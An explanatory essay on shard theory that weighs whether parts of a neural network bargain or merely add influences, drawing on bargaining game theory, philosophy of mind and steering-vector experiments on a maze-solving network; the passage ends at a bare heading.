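# Whether the parts of a neural network can bargain or only add up their influences

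## Where the idea of negotiating values comes from

Shard theory is an account of how values form in systems that learn from reward, including humans. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in a 2022 essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They describe a mind as having many learned influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than a single goal it tries to maximise. Each shard is tied to the kinds of situation in which reward once strengthened it. Writers on the theory speak of shards as bidding for plans, negotiating with one another and forming coalitions. These words come from how people who want different things deal with one another. A trained neural network is a large piece of arithmetic, and it is not obvious what in that arithmetic the words could refer to.

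### How reward shapes a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. A forward pass is one run from input to output, during which the weights stay fixed. If the network chooses between actions, the pass ends in a score for each option, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total:

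P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here z_a is the logit of option a, and the sum runs over all the options. If three options have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, one option's probability can rise only if another's falls. Raising the third logit from 0 to 2 lowers the first option's probability to 42%, even though its own logit hasn't changed.

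In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a reward signal scores the result, and a learning rule changes the weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. The main difficulty is credit assignment, which means determining which of the many computations that ran before the reward to strengthen. Artificial networks usually use gradients, which show whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would make the rewarded action more likely. The learning rule adjusts the weights slightly in those directions, and the next forward pass uses the new weights.

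Large systems also learn by predicting missing pieces of their data, such as the next word of a text, while the learning rule corrects their errors. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope argued that human brains and language models both get most of their cognition this way, with a little reinforcement learning added to direct it.

A circuit is a set of connected units that together compute something identifiable, such as whether an image contains a curve. "Component" is a looser term for any part of a trained network that a researcher can single out.

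### What a shard is

Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby who drinks some juice. The taste of sugar sets off the baby's innate reward circuitry. Credit assignment then strengthens computations that were active shortly before, including those that turned the baby towards the juice pouch and closed its hand. The next time a pouch is in view, those computations fire more readily, and if they lead to juice again, they grow stronger still. After enough repetitions the baby has a juice shard, a computation strengthened by past reinforcement that becomes active in certain contexts and then influences decisions. The shard is inactive when there is no juice around, such as in the bath.

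The same account is meant to explain adult values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, uses a friend's smile as an example of a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and this creates a pull towards friendship in certain contexts.

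Several shards can be active at once, but the baby has to do one thing at a time. Pope and Turner call the process that produces a single plan a kind of bidding. In their usage, the juice shard bids for a plan when it fires in a way that would, in the past, have made the baby more likely to carry out plans ending in juice. This definition does not require the shard to calculate anything.

Writers on animal brains have used the word in a similar way. In one account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, different brain regions specialise in different behaviours, such as fleeing or tracking prey. Each region sends a signal, or bid, to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The strength of the bid depends on the fish's surroundings and bodily state. The striatum lets the region with the strongest bid control the muscles and suppresses the other behaviours.

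### Udell's negotiation game

Negotiation implies more than bidding. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview on which Pope and Turner both gave feedback, sets out the idea of negotiation in full.

Udell's example begins with a baby who gets a lollipop onto its tongue more or less by accident. The baby's reward circuitry is too primitive to identify which computation was responsible, so it must use a crude rule. Udell guesses that it strengthens whatever changed in the brain's activity over the last 30 seconds, but not what was already running before. This rule will strengthen a computation that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field by reaching for it. It will also strengthen any random twitch from the same half-minute, but twitches don't keep producing lollipops, so they become tics at most. If crying tends to bring the red disk within reach, credit assignment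 strengthens the crying as well, and the computations for crying and reaching chain together into a larger one.

Udell thinks it perfectly adequate to treat a shard at this stage as a reflex, a behavioural sequence that an observation sets off, and he denies that it resembles an intelligent planner. But since shards together make up most or all of the neocortex, he expects the large ones to become quite intelligent. He writes that large shards "can be fruitfully modeled as playing a negotiation game together", one that mixes outright conflict with pure coordination.

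He is specific about what they have to play it with. Shards sit inside one skull, and Udell lists only three channels through which they can affect anything:

- their connections with one another;
- the body's motor outputs, which they share;
- the self-supervised training loop.

Connections let one circuit excite or dampen another directly. The motor outputs work indirectly, because what the body does determines what the brain perceives next, and so which shards become active. The training loop is the most speculative of the three, and Udell concedes that it is underexplained. He suggests that shards might keep chosen material in the loop to strengthen themselves or weaken competing shards, which from the outside would look like a person trying not to think certain thoughts.

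Udell's account of binge drinking is an example of the motor channel. Some people alternate between drinking heavily and carefully avoiding the bar. He proposes that a coalition of shards restrains an alcohol shard by steering the person away from anything that brings alcohol to mind, because a shard has no influence unless something activates it. When the person encounters a cue anyway, the alcohol shard activates and takes over. He gives much the same explanation for why people refuse heroin or turn down a law school that would feed their egotism.

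Shards that negotiate well would produce more orderly behaviour. Udell imagines them searching for a common policy that satisfies each capable shard in the contexts where it operates and leaves everything outside those contexts open. He compares this to moral philosophy, in which people test general principles against their intuitions about cases. With perfect negotiation, the whole agent would act roughly as if it were maximising a single utility function, a ranking of outcomes to which each shard contributes one term. Udell presents this as a research programme and thinks it will probably not succeed.

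The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Shard Theory* repeats the claim that shards in large networks can be sophisticated enough for negotiation games to describe them well, but it leaves out the caveat. It adds that this might explain akrasia, the habit of acting against one's own better judgement.

In the comments on Udell's overview, one reader pointed out that his examples count against the view that people simply pursue reward, but also fit several models in which nothing negotiates. Individual shards might be incapable of strategy and form a planner only when they work together. One shard might hold knowledge of the world that a baby gained by crawling round a room, another might hold a search procedure acquired while learning to find words, and reinforcement might later strengthen the tendency to run both at once. Alternatively, learning might favour coherence directly. An agent of either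 kind would also avoid experiences likely to change its aims, because keeping its aims helps it achieve them. Another reader found the detailed descriptions of human-like shards misleading, but was unsure whether this mattered.

### Shards that bid without planning

Pope and Turner gave a more modest account of shards in an essay published after Udell's overview. They denied that shards are full subagents, meaning components that are themselves agents and act on their own preferences, and estimated that most shards optimise about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does.

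Turner guessed that even the most advanced shards lack private world models, internal pictures of how things work that one shard could consult in relative isolation from the rest. He did not want readers to imagine shards as homunculi, little people inside the head. He also admitted that he knew too little about advanced shards and could only speculate.

There is some reason to doubt the guess, at least for people. Someone who is upset recalls upsetting things more easily, so different moods seem to draw on different stores of memory. If people choose by recalling how similar options turned out, each store works as a small world model. One might contain the fact that juice tastes sweet but nothing about thanking the adult who poured it. Udell leaves both possibilities open. Shards that share all their feature detectors draw on one world model, while shards with separate detectors each represent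 the world in their own way.

Lawrence Chan condensed the shard theory programme into nine theses, which a later forum post, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, lists again. According to the third, active shards bid for plans in a way that reinforcement learning has shaped. A separate planner makes the plans, and the shards influence its output. If recalling a memory of drinking juice at the right moment has tended to make the planner produce plans that end in juice, reinforcement will have strengthened the juice shard's tendency to recall it. If drawing the planner's attention to a nearby pouch would work even better but has never happened, there is no reason to expect the shard to do it, except by chance. Unlike a human negotiator, who can think up a new offer, a shard of this kind has only the moves that reward has already reinforced.

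As of late 2022, the theory did not specify what form a bid takes, how the planner works, how much weight each shard carries, or how the bids combine into one action. It also did not define shards precisely enough to identify them in a given network.

Quite different rules would count as ways of combining the shards' bids. In a toy version, each shard has one logit, and the agent follows each shard's advice with the probability that softmax assigns to it. Two shards with equal logits then each determine half of the agent's actions. If reinforcement raises one logit three points above the other, that shard determines about 95% of them. The lamprey's rule, under which the strongest signal alone determines the action, would also count. So would a settlement between the shards, if they have some means of reaching one.

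### The same vocabulary in machine-learning terms

Shard theory can plausibly be read as an empirical claim that, during training, reinforcement tends to build several loosely coupled, fairly independent circuits, each of which implements a behaviour that earned reward in the past. During a forward pass, each circuit becomes active to the degree that the present situation resembles the ones in which its behaviour was rewarded. The outputs then go through a normalising function such as softmax, which makes the probabilities sum to one. In this reading, shards "compete" only in the sense that a stronger push from one circuit leaves less probability for the others.

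Coalitions are harder to translate. A coalition might be two circuits that excite each other, with the early stages of each feeding activity into the other, so that the two tend to activate together. With further training, they might merge.

A network will not necessarily develop separate circuits that promote different actions. Most of its computation might go into identifying the situation, after which it produces the one action that suits. Any competition would then be between interpretations of the situation. Or the network might be one big circuit. Every reward would then shift the probability of every option by adjusting weights all over the network, and there would be no separable parts to compete or combine.

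When shard theory was new, the evidence was mixed. Researchers studying an image classifier found curve detectors feeding fur detectors and fur detectors feeding dog detectors, with so many connections between them that they hardly counted as separate parts. This fits the one-big-circuit view better. In language models, researchers had isolated more self-contained circuits, such as one that continues a repeated pattern. Hardly anyone had studied the insides of large networks trained by reinforcement learning, the kind the theory is mainly about.

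Even if a network has clearly separate parts, they may not be bargaining. A three-layer network trained by reinforcement can be described as one agent or as three agents that pass messages up a chain, and every weight will change in exactly the same way under both descriptions. It is just as easy to call the parts negotiators. A bargain needs parties with separate stakes and some way to refuse an offer, but a plain sum of influences can also produce something that looks like a compromise. So for a maze-solving network, a language model or a person trying to stay out of the bar, one has to ask what inside the system could serve as an offer, a refusal or a promise, and whether the choice would differ if the influences were only added up.

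## What a bargain requires and how it differs from a sum

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has had a formal account of bargaining since Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out which deal two rational people should expect to reach. A few years later Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the tactics people use on each other, especially the ways they tie their own hands. The back-and-forth of offers and refusals got its standard model from Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Taken together, these works give five conditions for a bargain:

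- separate stakes, so that each party gains or loses by the outcome independently of the other;
- a disagreement outcome, which is what each party gets if they make no deal;
- conduct that depends on a forecast of what the other party will do or accept;
- a channel through which the parties can make and refuse offers;
- commitment, a means by which a party binds itself to a later act that it would otherwise have reason not to perform.

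A component of a network influences a choice whenever it changes a logit, but it has a stake in the choice only if what the network does can be better or worse for it. It is hard to say what "better" could mean for a set of weights. One possibility is that a choice is better for a component if credit assignment later strengthens the component, and worse if it weakens it.

### What each theory needs

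Nash's solution uses only the stakes and the disagreement outcome. Nash describes a party's stake with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number according to how much that party wants it. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so doubling all of one party's numbers, or adding ten to each, describes the same preferences. The parties may also agree on a lottery, whose utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

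He then lays down three requirements. No other available agreement should be better for both parties. Parties in exactly matching positions should gain equally. And if the parties would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it when the list gets shorter, as long as the deal remains on it. Given that the units are arbitrary, Nash proved that only one rule meets these requirements. Among the agreements that leave both parties better off than no deal, it picks the one that maximises

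(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

where u is what a party gets from the agreement and d is what it would get from disagreement. A product is small when either factor is small, so a deal that gives one party almost nothing scores badly even if the other gains a great deal. Doubling one party's numbers doubles the product for every deal and leaves the choice unchanged.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash assigns them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so maximizing the sum of their utilities would leave it with Bill. The gains would then be 14 and 4. Their total would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56.

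This calculation does not represent communication, offers or the possibility that either person might back out. Nash assumes that the two people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes, and that they will agree to the solution. The disagreement outcome is fixed in advance, though *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) later extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role.

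Rubinstein's model does need offers. Two players have to divide a pie. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses it, and after a refusal they swap roles. Suppose the pie is worth 100, and each extra round reduces the first player's payoff by 1 and the second player's by 2. Rubinstein proved that the first player, who makes the opening proposal, gets the whole pie. The second player gains nothing by refusing an offer of zero, because they would lose 2 from the delay and could keep at most 1 of the pie in the next round. The first player would then accept no less than 99, since they could refuse, lose 1 from the delay, and get the whole 100.

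Each player acts on a forecast of the other's next move. Disagreement delays the deal, and the player who loses less by waiting gets the better deal. Commitment hardly matters, because accepting an offer ends the game and neither player can go back on it.

Only Schelling's account draws on all five conditions. He concentrates on how the parties divide a benefit, where more for one means less for the other, and leaves aside the search for deals that benefit everyone. Each party decides whether to concede based on what it expects the other to accept, knowing that the other is doing the same. The parties don't have to talk, because Schelling also covers tacit bargaining, in which rivals watch each other's behaviour and consider what expectations their own will create, as when a driver takes the right of way from a taxi. Two components of a network might bargain like this through their ordinary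 connections, without a special system for sending messages, but each would have to adjust its activity to the other's likely response.

Schelling's central claim is that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and he makes an enforceable bet with an outsider that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Paying $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't pay the outsider a modest sum to release the buyer.

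Promises are a form of commitment too. According to Schelling, parties need them whenever an agreement leaves either one with a reason to cheat. A kidnapper may want to free his prisoner in return for silence, and the prisoner may be happy to agree, but they have no deal unless they can find a way to hold the prisoner to his promise after his release. Parties who cannot enforce a promise can sometimes break it into small steps. Each then risks little at any one time, and both have a reason to stay honest because more steps will follow.

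### A choice between left and right

Suppose a network has to go left or right in each of two situations, and two of its components, A and B, benefit from opposite choices. In situation one, A gains 5 if the network goes left and B gains 1 if it goes right. In situation two, A gains 3 from left and B gains 2 from right. Each gains nothing when the network goes the other way.

A weighted sum multiplies each component's number for an option by a fixed weight, adds the results and favours the option with the highest total:

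w_A u_A + w_B u_B

With equal weights, left outweighs right 5 to 1 in situation one and 3 to 2 in situation two. The network goes left both times, so A gets 8 and B gets nothing.

A bargain also depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose a coin toss would then settle each situation, so that A would get 4 on average and B would get 1.5. The table compares the four possible plans.

| Plan | A gets | B gets | Sum, equal weights | Sum, B's weight doubled | A's gain over coin tosses | B's gain over coin tosses |
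|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | +4 | −1.5 |
| Left, right | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Right, left | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Right, right | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −4 | +1.5 |

Only one plan, left and then right, is better for both components than tossing coins. The product of their gains is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. Nash's rule excludes right and then left because both components lose, even though their two negative gains also multiply to 0.5. The Nash bargain is therefore left and then right, even if lotteries between the plans are allowed. Each component gives way in the situation where it has less to gain.

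The deal depends on linking the two situations. In situation one by itself, a coin toss is worth 2.5 to A and 0.5 to B, and any alternative that is better for one component is worse for the other. Schelling gives a similar example with two projects that each cost 3 and are each worth 2 to one party and 4 to the other. If they deal with the projects separately, the party who values them more has to pay for both. But if he can credibly threaten to abandon both unless the other party carries out one, the other party will spend 3 on that project because having both is worth 4 to him.

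Linking situations also creates a need for commitment. Once the network has gone left in situation one, A gets 8 in total by pushing left again, but only 5 by keeping the deal. Unless something holds A to the deal, B has no reason to give way at the start. If the two choices happen in separate forward passes, whatever holds A to the deal must persist from the first pass to the second.

### Why one pattern of behaviour is not enough

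Seeing the network go left and then right does not show that A and B struck a deal, because adding their influences can produce the same choices. If B's numbers count double, the totals favour left by 5 to 2 in situation one and right by 4 to 3 in situation two. Any weight for B between 1.5 and 5 times A's leads to the same choices.

For every Nash bargain, some weighted sum of the two parties' utilities selects the same agreement. To prove his theorem, Nash rescales the utilities so that each party gains exactly 1 from the solution, and he shows that no available agreement then has a higher total. In the example, A gains 1 over the coin tosses and B gains 0.5, so the rescaling doubles B's numbers. We therefore learn very little about whether a network's components bargained from finding that its behaviour maximises some weighted combination of their interests.

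Random sampling can also make addition look like a compromise. If the network uses the equal-weight numbers as logits and samples its action from a softmax, it goes left about 98% of the time in situation one and 73% of the time in situation two. In about 26% of runs, it therefore goes left in situation one and right in situation two, even though it has only added numbers and drawn at random.

A bargain differs from a sum in how it responds to a change in the disagreement outcome. Suppose that, without a deal, the network now goes left both times, so that A gets 8 and B gets 0. The gains from each turn stay the same. No plan gives A more than 8, so A has no reason to accept a deal, and the network goes left twice. Strictly speaking, Nash's formula does not apply here, because he considers only cases in which both parties could gain. Maximizing the sum that counts B double still sends the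 network left and then right, because the disagreement outcome does not appear in that sum.

Between these cases, the bargain can shift by degrees. If failing to agree would give A 6 and B nothing, the Nash solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of going left twice and a one-third chance of going left and then right. On average, A gets 7 and B gets about 0.67. Some changes to the outcome of failing to agree have no effect. If that outcome were going right and then left, which gives A 3 and B 1, the bargain would still be to go left and then right. An experimenter therefore has to pick a change that should move the bargain, because otherwise an unchanged choice is no evidence for a sum.

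The test does not depend on Nash's formula being right. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) presents a formal model of Schelling's theory in which players lose something by backing down from a demand. They either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and later concede at a loss. The model supports a different rule, the Kalai solution, which keeps the players' gains in a fixed proportion. This rule also measures gains from the disagreement outcome, so changing that outcome can change the deal.

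A weighted sum can still imitate a bargain if its weights vary with the disagreement outcome. Suppose a network trains on some tasks where disagreement leads to a coin toss and others where A wins by default. It might learn to give B a large weight in the coin-toss tasks and a small one in the others. Its choices would then change just as a bargain's would, even though A and B never dealt with each other. Whether this counts as a bargain depends on how much the word should require of the parties.

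### Whether the parties need minds

People make forecasts, offers and promises, but some philosophers think it is a mistake to say that parts of a system do. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Bennett and Hacker (2006) define it in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* as ascribing to a part something that makes sense only when ascribed to the whole. They argue that thinking and wanting belong to a person rather than her brain, just as flying belongs to an aeroplane rather than its engines.

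Bennett and Hacker base their argument on how people use words such as "believe". A little girl sees a cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it. Her behaviour is a reason to say that she thinks the cat is there. A part of her brain cannot look under the sofa, or look puzzled when there is no cat, so Bennett and Hacker see no grounds for saying that it believes anything.

They also think it is a mistake to say literally that a computer remembers or calculates, but the mistake is a different one, because the computer is not part of a larger thing that remembers or calculates. By this reasoning, it would be wrong to say that a shard in an artificial network wants something, and no better to say that the whole network does.

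The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the practice in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), a comment on their earlier book. He agrees that parts of the brain do not have fully fledged beliefs, but he thinks some of their processes are similar enough to guessing and deciding to justify stretching those words to cover them. A young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor while having only a hazy idea of what a doctor is, and in his view part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead.

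Dennett's broader method, the intentional stance, is to treat a system as an agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict its behavior. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, notes that Dennett attributes increasingly simple psychological properties as he applies the method to the brain. This is meant to avoid explaining one mind by putting another full-sized mind inside it.

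Bennett and Hacker are not persuaded. They argue that the child meets some of the usual standards for believing something, because she can answer questions and point to her father, while part of a brain meets none of them. They also ask whether a sort-of belief gives the brain part a reason to act or only a sort of reason for a sort of action, and they say the description explains nothing without an answer.

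Other philosophers reject the charge of fallacy. In *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of her book *Pieces of Mind*, Carrie Figdor argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who know about it do not accept it. She contrasts Dennett's position with Literalism, which holds that psychological words can apply to parts of the brain in their ordinary sense.

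Bennett and Hacker's question about what follows is worth asking about networks. If A and B bargained, it follows that a suitable change in the disagreement outcome would have changed the result. Calling two components negotiators adds nothing to calling them terms in a sum unless it leads to a prediction like this. Researchers can test such a prediction without first deciding whether either component has beliefs.

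Biologists have used bargaining models in much this way. *Negotiation of mutualism* applies one to a legume and a root nodule, where bacteria convert nitrogen into a form the plant can use. The model uses the growth rates of plant and nodule as their payoffs and treats the exchange between them like wage talks between a firm and a union. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* uses a bargaining model for two animals that can both gain from cooperating. It measures their payoffs in fitness and identifies a range of settlements that leave both better off. Neither model requires a nodule or an animal to have beliefs about an offer.

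Some of these models leave out forecasts completely. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* describes a line of work on "negotiation rules", in which each individual responds to what its partner did in the previous round according to a fixed formula:

x = ρ − λy

Here x is what the individual does, y is what its partner just did, and ρ and λ are inherited numbers. For example, x and y could be the effort that two parents put into feeding their young. If both parents have ρ = 3 and λ = 0.5, repeated adjustment brings each to an effort of 2. If one parent's ρ is only 2.4, that parent settles at 1.2 and the other rises to 2.4, which makes up part of the difference. Biologists call the end point a negotiated outcome, but each parent only reacts to the last round, without anticipating later ones. Evolution shapes ρ and λ over many generations, much as training shapes a network's weights.

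Taking account of the other party is not always an advantage. In a model by the economist Ellingsen, "obstinate" bargainers make demands that ignore their opponent, while "sophisticated" ones adapt to how they expect the opponent to play. When the amount to be divided is certain, evolution favours obstinate bargainers who insist on at least half, because sophisticated opponents foresee the demand and adjust to it. A component with a fixed demand could therefore still take part in a bargain if the other component made forecasts, but if neither did, their demands would conflict.

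Organisms also trade without contracts. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, explain that trade between non-human organisms needs terms that themselves discourage cheating. Being able to choose another partner is often enough. This substitute for commitment would be less useful inside a neural network, since a component usually cannot leave for another network if it gets a bad deal.

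Economists do not accept every biological use of bargaining theory. In *Bargaining in biology* (2010), the game theorist Ken Binmore surveyed the theory for biologists and used the biologist Joan Roughgarden's book *The Genial Gene* as a case study in mistakes to avoid. A bargaining model does not necessarily fit two organisms, or two components, just because they have different interests and end up somewhere in between. The model must also correctly specify the alternatives, including what each party would receive without a deal.

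### A strict and a thin reading

In the strict sense of "bargain", the parties meet all five conditions while the system is making its choice. They have separate stakes, have a fallback if they don't agree, act on forecasts of each other, can make and refuse offers, and can commit to what they agree. None of this requires consciousness. A forecast can be any computation in one component that tracks what the other is likely to do and affects the first component's activity. Bennett and Hacker might refuse to call that a forecast, but the computation would have the same effects whatever it was called.

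The thin reading requires only separate stakes, a disagreement outcome and a choice that depends on them the way a bargained choice would. It doesn't matter how the system arrives at the choice. A network that learned to change B's weight according to the disagreement outcome would qualify, even if A and B never affected each other.

People sometimes reach agreements in a similar way. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* discusses virtual bargaining, the theory that people often coordinate without exchanging offers, by doing what they would agree to if they could talk it over. They may imagine the conversation or arrive at the result without conscious thought.

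For the thin reading, it also matters how quickly the choice responds to a change in the fallback. A parent bird with fixed values of ρ and λ will follow the same rule after its fallback changes, though its descendants may evolve a different one. Likewise, a network might keep making the same choice until further training alters its weights. The adjustment would then come from training, not from the network itself. To test whether a trained network bargains, researchers should therefore change the fallback while keeping the weights fixed.

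Behaviour alone can provide evidence for a thin bargain. To show a strict one, researchers also have to find the process inside the network that produces it. They could block the connections between A and B and see whether the deal disappears. They could also alter only A's forecast of B and check whether A changes which outcome it promotes. If the choice still varies with the disagreement outcome after both changes, something other than negotiation between A and B is probably producing it.

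The shards in Udell's negotiation game would be bargaining in the strict sense. A shard that only bids, in Pope and Turner's sense, may have no fallback and do nothing except add to one option's score.

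## A maze-solving network with two goals

Shard theorists tested their account on a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, looked for the parts of the network that draw the mouse to a piece of cheese and edited them to see how the mouse's behaviour changed. The mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner of the maze, which raises the question of whether two goals in the same network bargain or their influences only add up.

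### The network and its training

The network is one of 15 that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put. It has no memory, so nothing it computes at one step carries over to the next.

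The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and reaching it earned a reward and ended the run. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. In one maze, the mouse went to the corner even though it was three squares from the cheese.

Calling these "two goals" is a simplification, because in some mazes the mouse reaches neither place. The researchers first described the work in a forum post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, where they admitted they had been wrong to dismiss such cases as exceptions.

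### What decides between cheese and corner

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path joins any two squares. In many of them there is a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 runs through such mazes and tried to predict from the layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They settled on three features:

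- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese as each distance increased. Logistic regression on the three features predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, but the researchers chose that form, so its success doesn't show that the network itself adds up influences.

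The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Leaving it out lowers accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other factors lowers it by less than one percentage point. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner. The strength of the cheese's influence therefore varies. Shard theory predicts this, because the network was rewarded for reaching cheese only near the corner.

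The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is odder, because an agent that only favored earlier rewards would respond to the number of steps instead. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the goal of reaching it. The evidence for this is weaker, because when they repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, including this one, the effect was zero in three and reversed in one.

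### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers its units output during a forward pass) form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid laid over the maze. The researchers looked through these channels and found 11 whose high values marked the cheese's position and moved when it moved.

To find out whether these channels affect the mouse's choices, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the 11 channels into a forward pass on the first maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

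A much smaller edit could also redirect the mouse. The researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

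### Two steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations during a forward pass, to change its behaviour without retraining it. Mini and colleagues made their "cheese vector" as follows:

1. They ran the network with the mouse at the start and the cheese in the maze, and recorded the activations halfway through.
2. They removed the cheese and recorded the activations again.
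3. They subtracted the second set from the first.

If the layer had only two activations, they might be (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, which gives a cheese vector of (1, 1). If the activations at a later square are (4, 2), subtracting the vector changes them to (3, 1), and the forward pass continues from there. At the starting square, subtracting the vector only recreates the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares it doesn't, so it might not have had a sensible effect. But in tests on 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square.

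The "top-right vector" came from Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when it can reach the extreme corner. Turner opened a path to that corner in a maze, without moving the mouse or the cheese, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this difference to the activations in later forward passes made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Turner also found that a vector from one maze could work in another, although vectors from small mazes sometimes made the mouse take strange routes in large ones.

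Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Mini and colleagues had not expected the two edits to combine so cleanly, and Turner describes their effects as roughly additive.

This is what one would expect if the network adds a pull towards the cheese to a pull towards the corner. But it isn't a demanding test, because both edits favour the corner. A more informative test would strengthen both pulls and check whether they cancel out in the right proportion. This wasn't possible with the cheese vector, because adding it didn't strengthen the pull of the cheese.

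### Where simple addition fails

Suppose the cheese adds 2 to the logit of one path and the corner adds 1 to the logit of the other. Softmax gives the cheese path a probability of 73%. Removing the cheese's contribution lowers this to 27%, and doubling it raises it to 95%. If the network only added such contributions, and the cheese vector measured one of them, adding the vector should have made the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, but it had little effect. Subtracting the top-right vector didn't make the mouse less likely to go to the corner either.

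The effect of an edit also grew unevenly with its size. In one maze, adding half the top-right vector changed the mouse's behaviour little, while adding the whole vector changed it a lot. Adding five times the vector had not much more effect than adding it once, and at 20 times the mouse's behaviour broke down.

Grietzer suggested that the cheese vector affects whether the network can detect cheese at a particular spot. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would strengthen a signal that was already clear. If so, the vector should also work in a different maze with the cheese in the same place, and it does. Subtracting it often has the same effect as removing the cheese, though not in every maze. A similar explanation might work for the top-right vector. If it signals an open path to the extreme corner, subtracting it would make little difference in a maze with no such path.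 Turner wrote that he didn't know why adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector failed. In a related network, trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in at least one maze.

These failures are evidence against a sum whose terms can grow without limit, but they are not evidence of bargaining. The network could still be adding signals that are capped. If the cheese signal can add at most 2 to a logit, for example, boosting it once it reaches that limit does nothing, while removing it lowers the logit by the full 2. None of the experiments varied a disagreement outcome, and it is hard to say what that would be in this network, which produces an action whether or not its parts "agree".

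A reader of Turner's post wondered whether a third circuit might set the weights of the other two. It would be surprising for the top-right vector to work in several mazes if it contained a route, since the walls differ. It would be less surprising if the vector changed how much the corner counts. The network's preference for the cheese path would then be roughly

w_cheese(x) · c − w_corner(x) · r

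where c and r are the pulls of the cheese and the corner, and the third circuit sets both weights according to the picture x. This could also explain why cheese counts for more near the corner. The two circuits would be like people whose dispute goes to a judge, and neither would need to forecast what the other will do. No one has found such a circuit in this network. The reader proposed writing one by hand into a toy network, to learn whether this kind of architecture can support it.

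Later work on the same network suggests that some of its parts aren't tied to either goal. High values in one channel of the last convolutional layer push the mouse upwards. When the cheese was in its usual region, a high value almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, usually away from the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting this channel to zero raised the share of runs that reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. Because going up leads to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, the channel doesn't consistently favor either goal. The researcher's hypothesis was that the last layers combine many pushes of this kind, and the strongest total determines where the mouse goes.

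### Why no deal can last from one step to the next

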